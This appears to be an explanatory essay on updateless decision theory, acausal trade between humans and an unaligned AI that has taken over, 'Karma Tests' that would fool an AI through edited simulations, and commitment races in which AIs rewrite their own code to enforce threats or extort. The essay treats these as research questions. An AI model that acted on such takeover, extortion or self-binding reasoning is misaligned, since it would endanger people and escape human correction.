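This money is real, and a participant in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* extended the idea to Dai's puzzle. In a large enough collection of universes, similar games will take place with the roles reversed, so a paperclip maximiser that gives way in one can expect staple maximisers to give way in others. Critics answered that this is a different problem, because the other parties do exist in it. The idea also doesn't transfer easily to civilisations. The facts of computer science are the same everywhere, so the difficulty of making AI safe is more like one digit than a hundred. An AI could gain by keeping deals of this kind only if it expected to benefit from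 other deals, about other logical facts.

You might also pay because you aren't sure you have the digit right. A predictor could find out what you would do if an odd digit were even by running a copy of you and tampering with the copy's calculator. You may be that copy. If you are, paying earns the real you $10,000, and if you aren't, it loses $100. Paying is worthwhile if you think there is more than about a 1% chance that someone has tampered with your calculator.

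### How far back to go

An agent that wants to act on only what it knew earlier has to choose how far back to go. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, has no doubt that he should judge his decisions from roughly what he knew in 2012, but he finds it far from obvious whether he should go back further. He could go back to 2011, when he was just starting to think about these arguments, to an idealised version of his first coherent beliefs, or even to a state in which he was mostly ignorant of his own values or "ignorant about basic arithmetic facts".

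People only have to reason from what they knew a few years ago to find the deal attractive, since nobody knew then how hard it was to build safe AI, and nobody knows now. But a newly built AI may never have been ignorant of the computer science that settled the matter, and once it understands that its goals differ from its makers', it has strong evidence that they failed to make it safe. To keep the deal, it would have to reason from a state of ignorance that it may never have been in.

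The effects are larger if an agent reasons as if it didn't know its own values. A commenter on Soares's criticisms of these rescues hoped that, under a fully worked-out updateless theory, an agent would go back until it was unsure which agent it was. An AI that didn't know whether it was the AI or one of the humans would have an obvious reason to treat the humans well. The commenter hadn't thought about this much and warned that it could be crazy.

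A second commenter, who shared the intuition, pointed out that functional decision theory only partly captures it, because the theory still evaluates a decision's results by one particular agent's goals. An AI also wouldn't need to forget its goals to take over the world, so people would have to work out a theory that makes it do so and build that in from the start. And an agent that doesn't know its own goal must compare paperclips with human lives before it can average over them, but decision theory provides no common scale for this.

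Going further back also makes it harder for an agent to work out what to do. *Embedded Agency* points out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. An agent that knew no arithmetic couldn't calculate the value of paying the predictor.

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* considers a predictor who comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent pays every time, since a bet that was worth accepting once is worth accepting again. After a hundred weeks she has paid $10,000 because of a result that never happened. If the predictor uses a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin, even people who would pay over a coin toss may feel that they are wasting their money.

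The main worry in the essay is that an updateless agent may never really learn. Suppose you initially think you have a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on what she has learned. You are then born on Earth. If you are updateless, you will refuse counterfactual muggings here for the sake of lizards you now know you will never meet. An agent has to begin with a broad range of hypotheses to learn about the world, and any of them could contain something like the lizards.

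As one remedy, the essay considers making the agent take every fact into account eventually, though perhaps not at once. The agent would pay the weekly predictor for a while and then stop. An imaginary critic objects that the agent will want to rewrite itself so that it never stops paying. The essay replies that nobody has proved that a fully updateless agent would want to remain updateless. It adds that if people can see that such an agent has trouble learning, a rational agent could see this too.

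The agent's hypotheses could also bargain with one another. Paying in ordinary counterfactual mugging then looks less attractive, because the branch that pays gets nothing back and would agree only as part of a larger bargain. Such a bargain might also have a limit, since a branch willing to give up $100 once need not do so every week forever. Similarly, an AI might give up one planet for the sake of an impossible world but refuse to give up a galaxy.

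*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (UDT is updateless decision theory) recommends that people who want to be updateless start from a fairly recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know today. It says that a powerful agent would choose to become updateless about things it has yet to learn, but that there is no strong reason for it to ignore what it already knows. On this view, humans could make a promise now that would bind them if safe AI turned out to be easy, but an AI that adopted the same policy just after taking over would already know too much to have any reason to reciprocate.

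### Karma Tests

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a proposal from April 2025, tries to give the missing party a physical stand-in. It supposes that a powerful civilisation runs simulations in which mathematics appears to be different. The simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can edit the minds of the simulated creatures so that the creatures never think of certain truths, believe falsehoods instead, and find these confirmed by everything they observe.

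The simulators would mostly tamper with what the proposal calls "Kingmaker Logic", the part of mathematics and logic that determines which kind of agent ends up ruling the universe. In one example, a group of old women have mastered magic and rule their world. Whenever they reason from first principles, the simulators make them believe that mathematics proves magic should exist. After a few years the simulators bring them out of the simulation. They receive far more resources in the real world if they were kind to the weak, or an ordinary citizen's life, without reward or punishment, if they were cruel.

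An AI that has taken over may calculate that humans were almost certain to lose and so could never have given it anything. But if it takes Karma Tests seriously, it can't rule out that someone has tampered with the calculation. Under the proposal, it would devote only a billionth of the universe to weaker agents. If the reward were a second universe, the AI should agree as long as it saw more than a one-in-a-billion chance of receiving it.

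This is the worry about the tampered calculator on a much larger scale. It doesn't make the easy world exist. If safe AI is hard, hardly any humans survive to run the tests, and the AI spares us only because it can't rule the tests out. The proposal's answer is that the simulators needn't be human. Any civilisation with a conflict in which one side fears losing everything might run such tests to give the winners a reason for mercy.

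It also suggests that the outer universe could be so large that the reward would be a googolplex times more paperclips. With a reward that large, almost any probability would be high enough. But anyone could then get an AI that reasoned this way to do something else by describing a large enough reward for it.

The first objector replied that humans running such tests to influence an AI is little evidence of how common the tests are elsewhere, and that a civilisation without an unsolved AI problem would have no reason to run them. The objector also doubted that people would ever understand a superintelligence well enough to deceive every part of its mind. The proposer answered that even a remote possibility of being in such a test would be enough to influence the AI. The test subjects could be no cleverer than humans, and a friendly superintelligence could edit their minds much later. Whenever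 a subject noticed an inconsistency, the superintelligence could rewind the subject's thoughts and try again.

Matolcsi had a more basic objection: the AI wouldn't know whom to please. If the simulators are crystal people, for example, they may care mostly that nobody breaks rocks. An AI that doubts logic can't rely on its own idea of what an agent is. Matolcsi had no idea what he should do to please the beings who hold power in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

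The proposer answered that the AI should be kind to every weaker agent, since it will have about 10²² stars, which is enough room for humans, octopuses and insects. Matolcsi replied that if the AI can't take the words "agent" and "existing" for granted, it might owe something to everyone who could have existed, and there isn't room for all of them. The AI might guess that the simulators want something simple, such as kindness, but complicated wishes might be more likely in a world with different mathematics. The proposer also expected creatures who enjoy others' misery to be rare, because evolution tends not to produce them. Matolcsi pointed out that beings in a logically impossible world needn't have evolved.

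The proposer conceded that no one can imagine some impossible worlds, such as one where 2 + 2 = 5, because the reasoning we would use to picture it relies on 2 + 2 being 4. Matolcsi agreed that deals across logical possibilities could benefit both sides and would be worth trying eventually, but he saw a decent chance that they wouldn't work at all.

### Coalitions that widen step by step

Matolcsi would start with a deal between the winners, human or AI, in quantum branches that separated after the AI race began, which he dates to the day ChatGPT came out. These parties have a lot in common, and the starting date is a *Schelling point*, an option that people can settle on without communicating because it stands out. Once they had learned to live together, they could make a deal with the winners in branches that separated earlier, and then earlier still. Later they could include worlds with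 different physical facts, and only at the end worlds with different logical facts. Matolcsi says he largely got this view from a conversation with Richard Ngo, another writer on AI.

Each step would be harder than the one before, because the parties would have less in common and find it harder to guess one another's values. Matolcsi still mostly stands by his original proposal, which he now sees as a natural first step. He worries that Karma Tests go straight to the last step.

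His order seems sensible, but it delays help for the people who most need the logical deal. If safe AI is hard, nearly all the winners in nearby branches are AIs, and the first coalition will include hardly any humans. Going back further may add some, as it did in the trade between branches. If it doesn't, humanity has to wait for the final step, but an AI has to decide during the takeover, or soon afterwards, whether to spare its makers. It would need to foresee the later bargains well enough to act on them before any coalition had formed.

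### Caring only about the real world

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* rejects such policies for a simpler reason: "We only care about this universe." An AI that is updateless from the moment it starts running will give up resources for the sake of universes that its makers know aren't real. If its starting beliefs differ from theirs, it will keep doing so however much it learns. The essay calls this sacrifice a tax and considers it a failure to give the AI the right goals, even if the AI is powerful enough to bear it.

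In the deal between the easy and hard worlds, the tax could also work in our favour. If safe AI is easy, our own AI gives up ten planets and gets nothing in return, but if it is hard, a hostile AI honours the deal and we live. Before anyone knows which is true, the deal offers an average gain of 495 planets by human values. But an AI that honours bargains with impossible worlds may find other bargains that require using Earth for something else. The essay also argues, from general reasoning about learning rather than tests, that agents who commit themselves before learning much about the world are unlikely to come to power. If so, an AI that takes over probably acts on what it knows.

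Wei Dai himself has become less confident in updateless decision theory. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend a future fortune on comic books. Someone asked how he could think this and still endorse a theory that tells people to honour such commitments. He answered that he no longer fully endorses it. He still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows, but he thinks it has many open problems and that somebody may eventually find something better. He would follow it in future only if he thought it right at the time, not because an earlier self had committed him to it. He objects even more strongly to building it into AIs, since they might never give it up.

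One problem on his list is that updateless decision theory assumes agents have no values that depend on who or where they are, such as a wish for their own survival, but humans seem to have such values. Another is that agents may race to commit themselves before thinking about one another, and it isn't clear how to make an agent updateless about logic without creating this problem.

Dai didn't accept every criticism of the theory, however. Another participant cared only about the real world, and saw no independent reason why a person's earlier plans should bind her later self. Dai found it puzzling that someone with this view would ever want to overrule her later self, who knows more about the real world than she does.

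The critic answered with the example of Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, she wants the driver to expect payment, but at the cash machine in town she would rather keep her money. She cares about the same world at both times, but her incentives have changed. An AI that has taken over in the hard world is like the hitchhiker at the cash machine, except that it has received no benefit beforehand.

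## Whether committing early gives an advantage

Parfit's hitchhiker does better if she can commit in the desert to paying the driver, because the driver will then expect the money and give her a ride. This commitment benefits both of them. In other games, an agent who commits early gains at the expense of whoever has to respond, so each player has a reason to commit before the others.

### The game of chicken

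Suppose Alice and Bob are playing chicken, driving straight at each other. A driver who swerves hits a hedge and loses 20 points. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10. If both go straight, they crash and lose 100 each. The first number in each cell is Alice's.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | −20, −20 | −20, 10 |
| **Alice goes straight** | 10, −20 | −100, −100 |

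If Alice decides to go straight without thinking about Bob, and Bob predicts this, his best move is to swerve. Her decision is in his logical past but his isn't in hers, so he is the one who has to adapt. His skill at prediction gains him nothing. Alice needs no such skill, since Bob would also have to swerve if her accelerator were jammed.

Suppose that two drivers who haven't committed toss a coin to decide who swerves, so that each loses 5 points on average. Let *q* be the probability that Bob has already committed himself to going straight without thinking about Alice. If she does the same, she can expect

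10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*.

If she waits to see what he has done, she tosses the coin when he hasn't committed and swerves when he has, so she can expect

−5(1 − *q*) − 20*q*.

Committing is better when *q* is below 15/95, or about 16%.

When nobody else commits, Alice gains 15 points by committing. But other drivers can reason the same way, and committing stays attractive until about 16% of them do it. By then each driver loses 7.4 points on average instead of 5, and about one pair in forty crashes.

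These figures assume that Alice can infer nothing about Bob's choice from her own. If Bob is her exact copy, either both commit or neither does, so by evidential or logical reasoning she should compare losing 100 if both commit with losing 5 if neither does. Wei Dai similarly pointed out in 2009 that an agent who tries to get ahead by thinking less has to consider that her opponent may decide to think less for the same reason. The similarity between agents that makes acausal trade possible would also discourage them from racing to commit first.

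Moving first isn't always an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, the player who can work out the other's move wins. A general wants to know the enemy's plan before choosing his own. A buyer and seller who are both unsure of the fair price may each want the other to name a figure first. Committing early helps mainly when the other player would rather give in than fight.

### Smart losers

Dai argued in 2003 that being cleverer can leave a player worse off, as part of an explanation for why evolution hasn't made people smarter. In his example, many players meet repeatedly in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, she gets 3 and the other loses 10. Half of the results become public and the rest stay secret, apparently at random. Everyone cooperates with players in good standing, and a player loses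 her good standing if a public result shows that she defected against someone in good standing.

Suppose a player values each round 70% as much as the one before, so all her future rounds together are worth about 2.3 present ones. She gains 1 point now by defecting against a player in good standing. But there is an even chance that people find out, and then she loses 2 points in every later round. Her expected loss is about 2.3 points, so she cooperates.

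Suppose a few smart players notice that the pattern isn't really random and can predict which results will stay secret. They defect in those games and cooperate in the rest, and everyone knows who they are. An ordinary player who cooperates with a smart one loses 10 points half the time. If she defects, she avoids that loss and gains 1 point the other half of the time, which makes her 5.5 points better off on average, while her expected loss from a damaged reputation is still at most about 2.3. Ordinary players therefore defect against smart ones. If a tenth of the players are smart, an ordinary player averages 1.8 points a round and a smart one at most 0.2.

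Smart players could try to hide their intelligence, but Dai thought they would then have to give up most of its benefits. The economist Robin Hanson (2003) replied that people can be smart in some areas and truly bad at thinking in others, so they don't have to fake it. People who tried to fake it often got caught. He suggested that evolution made people bad at thinking about economics, and that others are wary of economists because economists are better at it.

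Years later Yudkowsky objected that the smart players in this story are following a bad decision theory. He argued that they should cooperate even in secret games, since ordinary players would predict this and trust them. Dai answered that ordinary players can't simulate smart ones. They only learn from experience how smart players tend to behave, so how they treat a particular smart player doesn't depend on what she does in secret. The dependence condition therefore fails, and she does better by defecting. Yudkowsky accepted that smart players might still lose out to people with mistaken beliefs about them, but he didn't consider that a fault in the smart players' reasoning.

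### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences. They don't care how their options came about, so they respond to a harm in the same way whether it arose by accident or somebody created it to pressure them. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they will give in to a believable threat unless doing so would invite too many more. Concern for reputation usually limits this behaviour. Even a child who thinks this way won't hand over her lunch money if that means losing it every day. But when the stakes are very high, reputation may not matter enough to prevent it.

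A *commitment race* is a situation in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns or thinks about what the others will do. "Before" refers to the order in which an agent learns and commits, not to clock time. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, agents learn about one another at their own pace, and at each point they give way to the commitments they have learned about so far. An agent born a thousand years after her opponent can still be the earlier party if she commits without studying him and he studies her before committing.

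The race therefore rewards agents for committing before they have learned much. Kokotajlo compares it to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game or to let the prize grow. Both gain if the game goes on longer, but each would rather be the one who ends it. Similarly, all the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit sooner. The pressure is worse in an acausal setting, because the other agents work out one's actual reasoning and bluffing is impossible.

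He uses the folk theorem to suggest how much the earlier party can gain. Under the theorem, a repeated prisoner's dilemma has many stable arrangements, including the one described earlier in which one player averages $4 a round and the other $1.50. Suppose Alice commits to that arrangement, with the $4 going to her, and to defecting forever if Bob ever breaks it. If Bob learns this before he has committed to anything, he goes along with it, because he gets $1.50 a round that way and only about $1 if he resists. If Bob had been the earlier party, he could have had the $4.

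Dai asked how the theorem shows this, and Kokotajlo conceded that the theorem doesn't prove it. Committing first is just one way for a player to create the expectation of punishment that keeps her favourite arrangement in place.

The worst result is that several agents commit without knowing about one another, which can go wrong even if none of them is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the *Nash bargaining solution* gives, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

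Suppose two AIs have to divide 100 stars. The first has no use for more than 50, while the second could use them all. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 33 and the second 67, so that each gets two thirds of what it could use. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's idea of a fair division as an attack, and they go to war over the 17-star difference between the two solutions.

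One objection is that extortion and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies in *The Commitment Races problem* that an AI could make a devastating commitment by changing its own code, whereas people can rarely bind themselves for life. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against, and might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would take advantage of it if it looked weak. Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. He isn't certain commitment races are a big problem, and his case for them rests on reasoning about idealised agents rather than observed behaviour.

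### What this means for trade between civilisations

In the earlier example, the survivors could trade anywhere from just over nine planets to 9,000 for Earth's safety. Either side does best to accept a firm proposal within that range, whether the survivors offer ten planets or the AI demands 8,900. If each side fixes its terms without considering the other, Earth is lost, even though any deal in the range would have suited them both.

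A young civilisation could be the logically earlier party in this bargain because it is weak. If its people had resolved to offer ten planets and no more, an AI clever enough to work this out would find the resolution in its logical past and could only accept or reject the offer. This helps only if the resolution really binds the people and the AI did not fix its own terms before looking at theirs.

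Committing early also makes threats possible. An offer leaves the other party better off than if the two had never considered each other, and a threat leaves it worse off. An AI that would have used Earth for paperclips but spares it in return for ten planets is making an ordinary trade. If the AI would have spared Earth anyway, out of slight kindness, but commits itself to killing everyone unless survivors pay, it is practising extortion. The survivors pay ten planets for an intact Earth in both cases, and they may find it hard to tell whether they are trading or being extorted. If they pay an extortionist, they give other slightly kind AIs a reason to practise extortion.

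Dai worries that distant extortion could be much worse than extortion between people. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working and must watch for revolts, whereas a distant exploiter could demand that a civilisation build an AI with the exploiter's goals and let it take over. Distant agents have no reason to threaten a civilisation that never works out what they would threaten, so thinking carefully about possible trading partners could be dangerous.

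### Whether present promises bind future people

This danger came up when Matolcsi proposed committing to reward AIs that spare people. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, one commenter called acausal trade "potentially really scary" and warned against unnecessarily strong commitments. The commenter advised him to commit only to thinking carefully about the scheme later, and to carrying it out if it still seemed good.

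Another commenter doubted that Matolcsi could commit himself even if he wanted to, arguing that nothing people do today would bind them after superintelligence arrives. The reply was that an AI wouldn't know whether people would keep the promise either, and might accept even if it put the chance at 50%. A 50% chance halves the value of the offer, so at a survivors' weight of 0.1 the smallest offer the AI would accept would rise from nine planets to eighteen, which survivors could easily give up.

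Matolcsi granted that a blanket promise would be unwise while nobody knows how to deal with blackmail. But he wanted something firmer than a promise to think it over, and settled on the conditional promise described earlier.

Such a promise depends on the later person wanting to keep it. One commenter thought people might keep it out of moral uncertainty, in case they owe something to their former selves, but didn't expect future people to see it that way. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* notes that even between people on Earth, contracts over future income typically aren't enforceable under common law, and suggests that some deals would have to rely on AI systems to settle disputes and enforce the terms.

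People's limited ability to bind themselves has an advantage, since it makes mistakes harder to lock in. Kokotajlo writes in *The Commitment Races problem* that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned about updatelessness, and is now glad he had no way to make the resolution stick. He also tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it.

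But waiting can rule out some deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while both are uncertain, so the two sides have to make them before there is time for serious reflection. For example, two groups that each have an even chance of controlling the future might both prefer to agree now to share it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to agree. The deal between the easy world and the hard world has the same structure, so people who follow the advice to wait until they understand the hard world better may wait too long to make it.

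### Would becoming updateless help?

Updatelessness may not prevent commitment races. An updateless agent need not fear learning about a bully, because learning about him doesn't force her to give in. But Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so agents may race to do that too.

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness doesn't solve most of these problems, because what an updateless agent does depends on the beliefs she started with. In the game of chicken, for example, an updateless driver who starts out thinking that 10% of drivers commit blindly will commit herself, since that is below the threshold of 16%. One who starts out at 20% will wait. Two drivers who both start at 10% will crash, whatever they learn about each other on the way. If they were willing to respond to what they learned, they could avoid the crash, but then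 any driver who had committed could make them swerve.

Soto regards this as a basic trade-off between bargaining power and the ability to adapt. He accepts that agents can often do better in practice, because real agents tend to think in particular ways, but he doubts that any method works for every set of starting beliefs. An agent's starting beliefs are also likely to leave a lot out, especially about what other agents might do.

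Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be clever enough to avoid such disasters. They could, for instance, work out a joint plan that is good for everyone and each do their part. Soto thinks this could happen if they all start out confident enough that the others will take part. But however intelligent an agent is, it has to think about the others to find the plan, and an agent racing to commit first avoids doing that for fear of losing bargaining power.

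### Refusing threats

If others can predict that an agent will never give in to threats, they have no reason to threaten her. In 2009 Yudkowsky recommended responding only to proposals that one would want to encourage. Under this rule, the agent should accept an offer of silver for gold at a rate that benefits both sides, but refuse to pay a ransom to someone who has resolved to destroy the universe without it, even if she dies as a result.

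Refusing to give in may not protect the target, because the person making the threat may have committed himself before learning that she refuses. The commitment may have been worth making on average, given what he believed at the time, and he now carries it out even though it does him no good. Kokotajlo agrees that an agent who refuses can't be exploited but can still be harmed. Refusal also requires a line between threats and fair demands, and the two AIs with their 100 stars drew that line in different places.

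Kokotajlo is still fairly optimistic. Most agents have a history, and evolution or culture will have given many of them some defence against exploitation, such as a sense of honour or fairness. The more such agents there are, the more a bully loses in pointless fights. An AI could also put off thinking about what hostile agents may have committed to until it had found good ways to bargain. Dai is less hopeful, since people are often bad at resisting threats and an AI that learns from them may be no better. Kokotajlo replies that human society mostly works anyway. For example, kidnapping for ransom is rare in most places because governments suppress it, even though many people would pay to free a relative.

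A less drastic policy is to refuse just often enough that bullying doesn't benefit the bully. A commenter on Soto's argument proposed that an agent should first look for a fair joint plan. If the other side won't take part, the agent should act so that the other side can expect slightly less than it would have received under that plan. In chicken, the fair plan is the coin toss, which gives each driver −5 points on average. Suppose Bob meets a driver who has committed to going straight, and he goes straight himself with probability *r*. The committed driver can expect 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* points. When *r* is above about 14%, this is less than −5, so committing is worse for that driver than tossing the coin.

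With this policy at 14%, Bob loses about 31 points on average when he meets a committed driver, compared with 20 if he always swerves. He benefits only if other drivers work out his policy before they decide whether to commit. But the policy does limit the damage when two sides disagree about what is fair. The AI that thinks a 50–50 split is fair could accept a demand for 67 stars slightly less than three quarters of the time. The other AI would then expect slightly less than 50 stars from making the demand, and they would fight in about a quarter of cases instead of always.

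Limiting the damage from a commitment race may be more realistic than preventing one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligence could resist distant influence just by committing before it simulated other agents. Within days, a notice of a potentially fatal flaw in this argument appeared at the top. The revised claim is that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed solution could keep the conflict from escalating to disaster.

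Some researchers hope to make conflict less destructive without settling who should get what. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how agents play a game so that none of them ends up worse off, however they would otherwise have played it. If the two drivers could reduce the loss from a crash from 100 points to 30, and otherwise behaved as before, their average loss in the race described earlier would fall from 7.4 points to 5.6. They would have to keep choosing as if a crash still meant losing 100 points, since otherwise the smaller loss would tempt more of them to commit. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published a research agenda on such arrangements in April 2026. One critic of Kokotajlo's optimism would concentrate on putting these safeguards in place first and leave the choice of bargaining strategy to cleverer AIs.

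### The boomerang protocol

Another proposal, the *boomerang protocol*, gives agents time to take back a hasty commitment. Each agent registers its commitment with a trusted system that records the time. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, such as a minute. Before then, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. An agent that committed later may make its decision depend on the earlier agent's decision.

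Suppose that one second into the game, Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob, who hasn't noticed, does the same. They would crash without the protocol. Under the protocol, Alice submits "I keep my commitment" and Bob submits "If Alice keeps hers, I withdraw mine." When the system opens both decisions, Alice goes straight and Bob swerves, so she gains 10 points and he loses 20.

Alice and Bob can improve on this with an extra rule that lets her withdraw her commitment on condition that he keeps a promise. Bob can then promise to stop his car, declare Alice the braver driver and give her one point if she stops too, and she can safely accept. If she values the declaration at 10 points, she ends up with 11 and he loses only 1.

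The rules are meant to confine the race to the opening seconds. Nobody may reveal a sealed decision early, since that would start a new race to announce first. The protocol enforces this by letting anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. An agent might still evade the rule by announcing her decision and paying a reliable third party to submit it for her. She might also ignore the order and go straight anyway, to gain a reputation for ruthlessness that would help her in later games.

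The hardest part is getting everyone to use the system, because agents who expect to win a race have little reason to give up their advantage. AIs on Earth might manage it with a shared computer network or an international body. Civilisations in different universes have no shared registry for their commitments and no shared clock to show whose came first. They can't simply use logical time instead, since they may not agree on the ordering.
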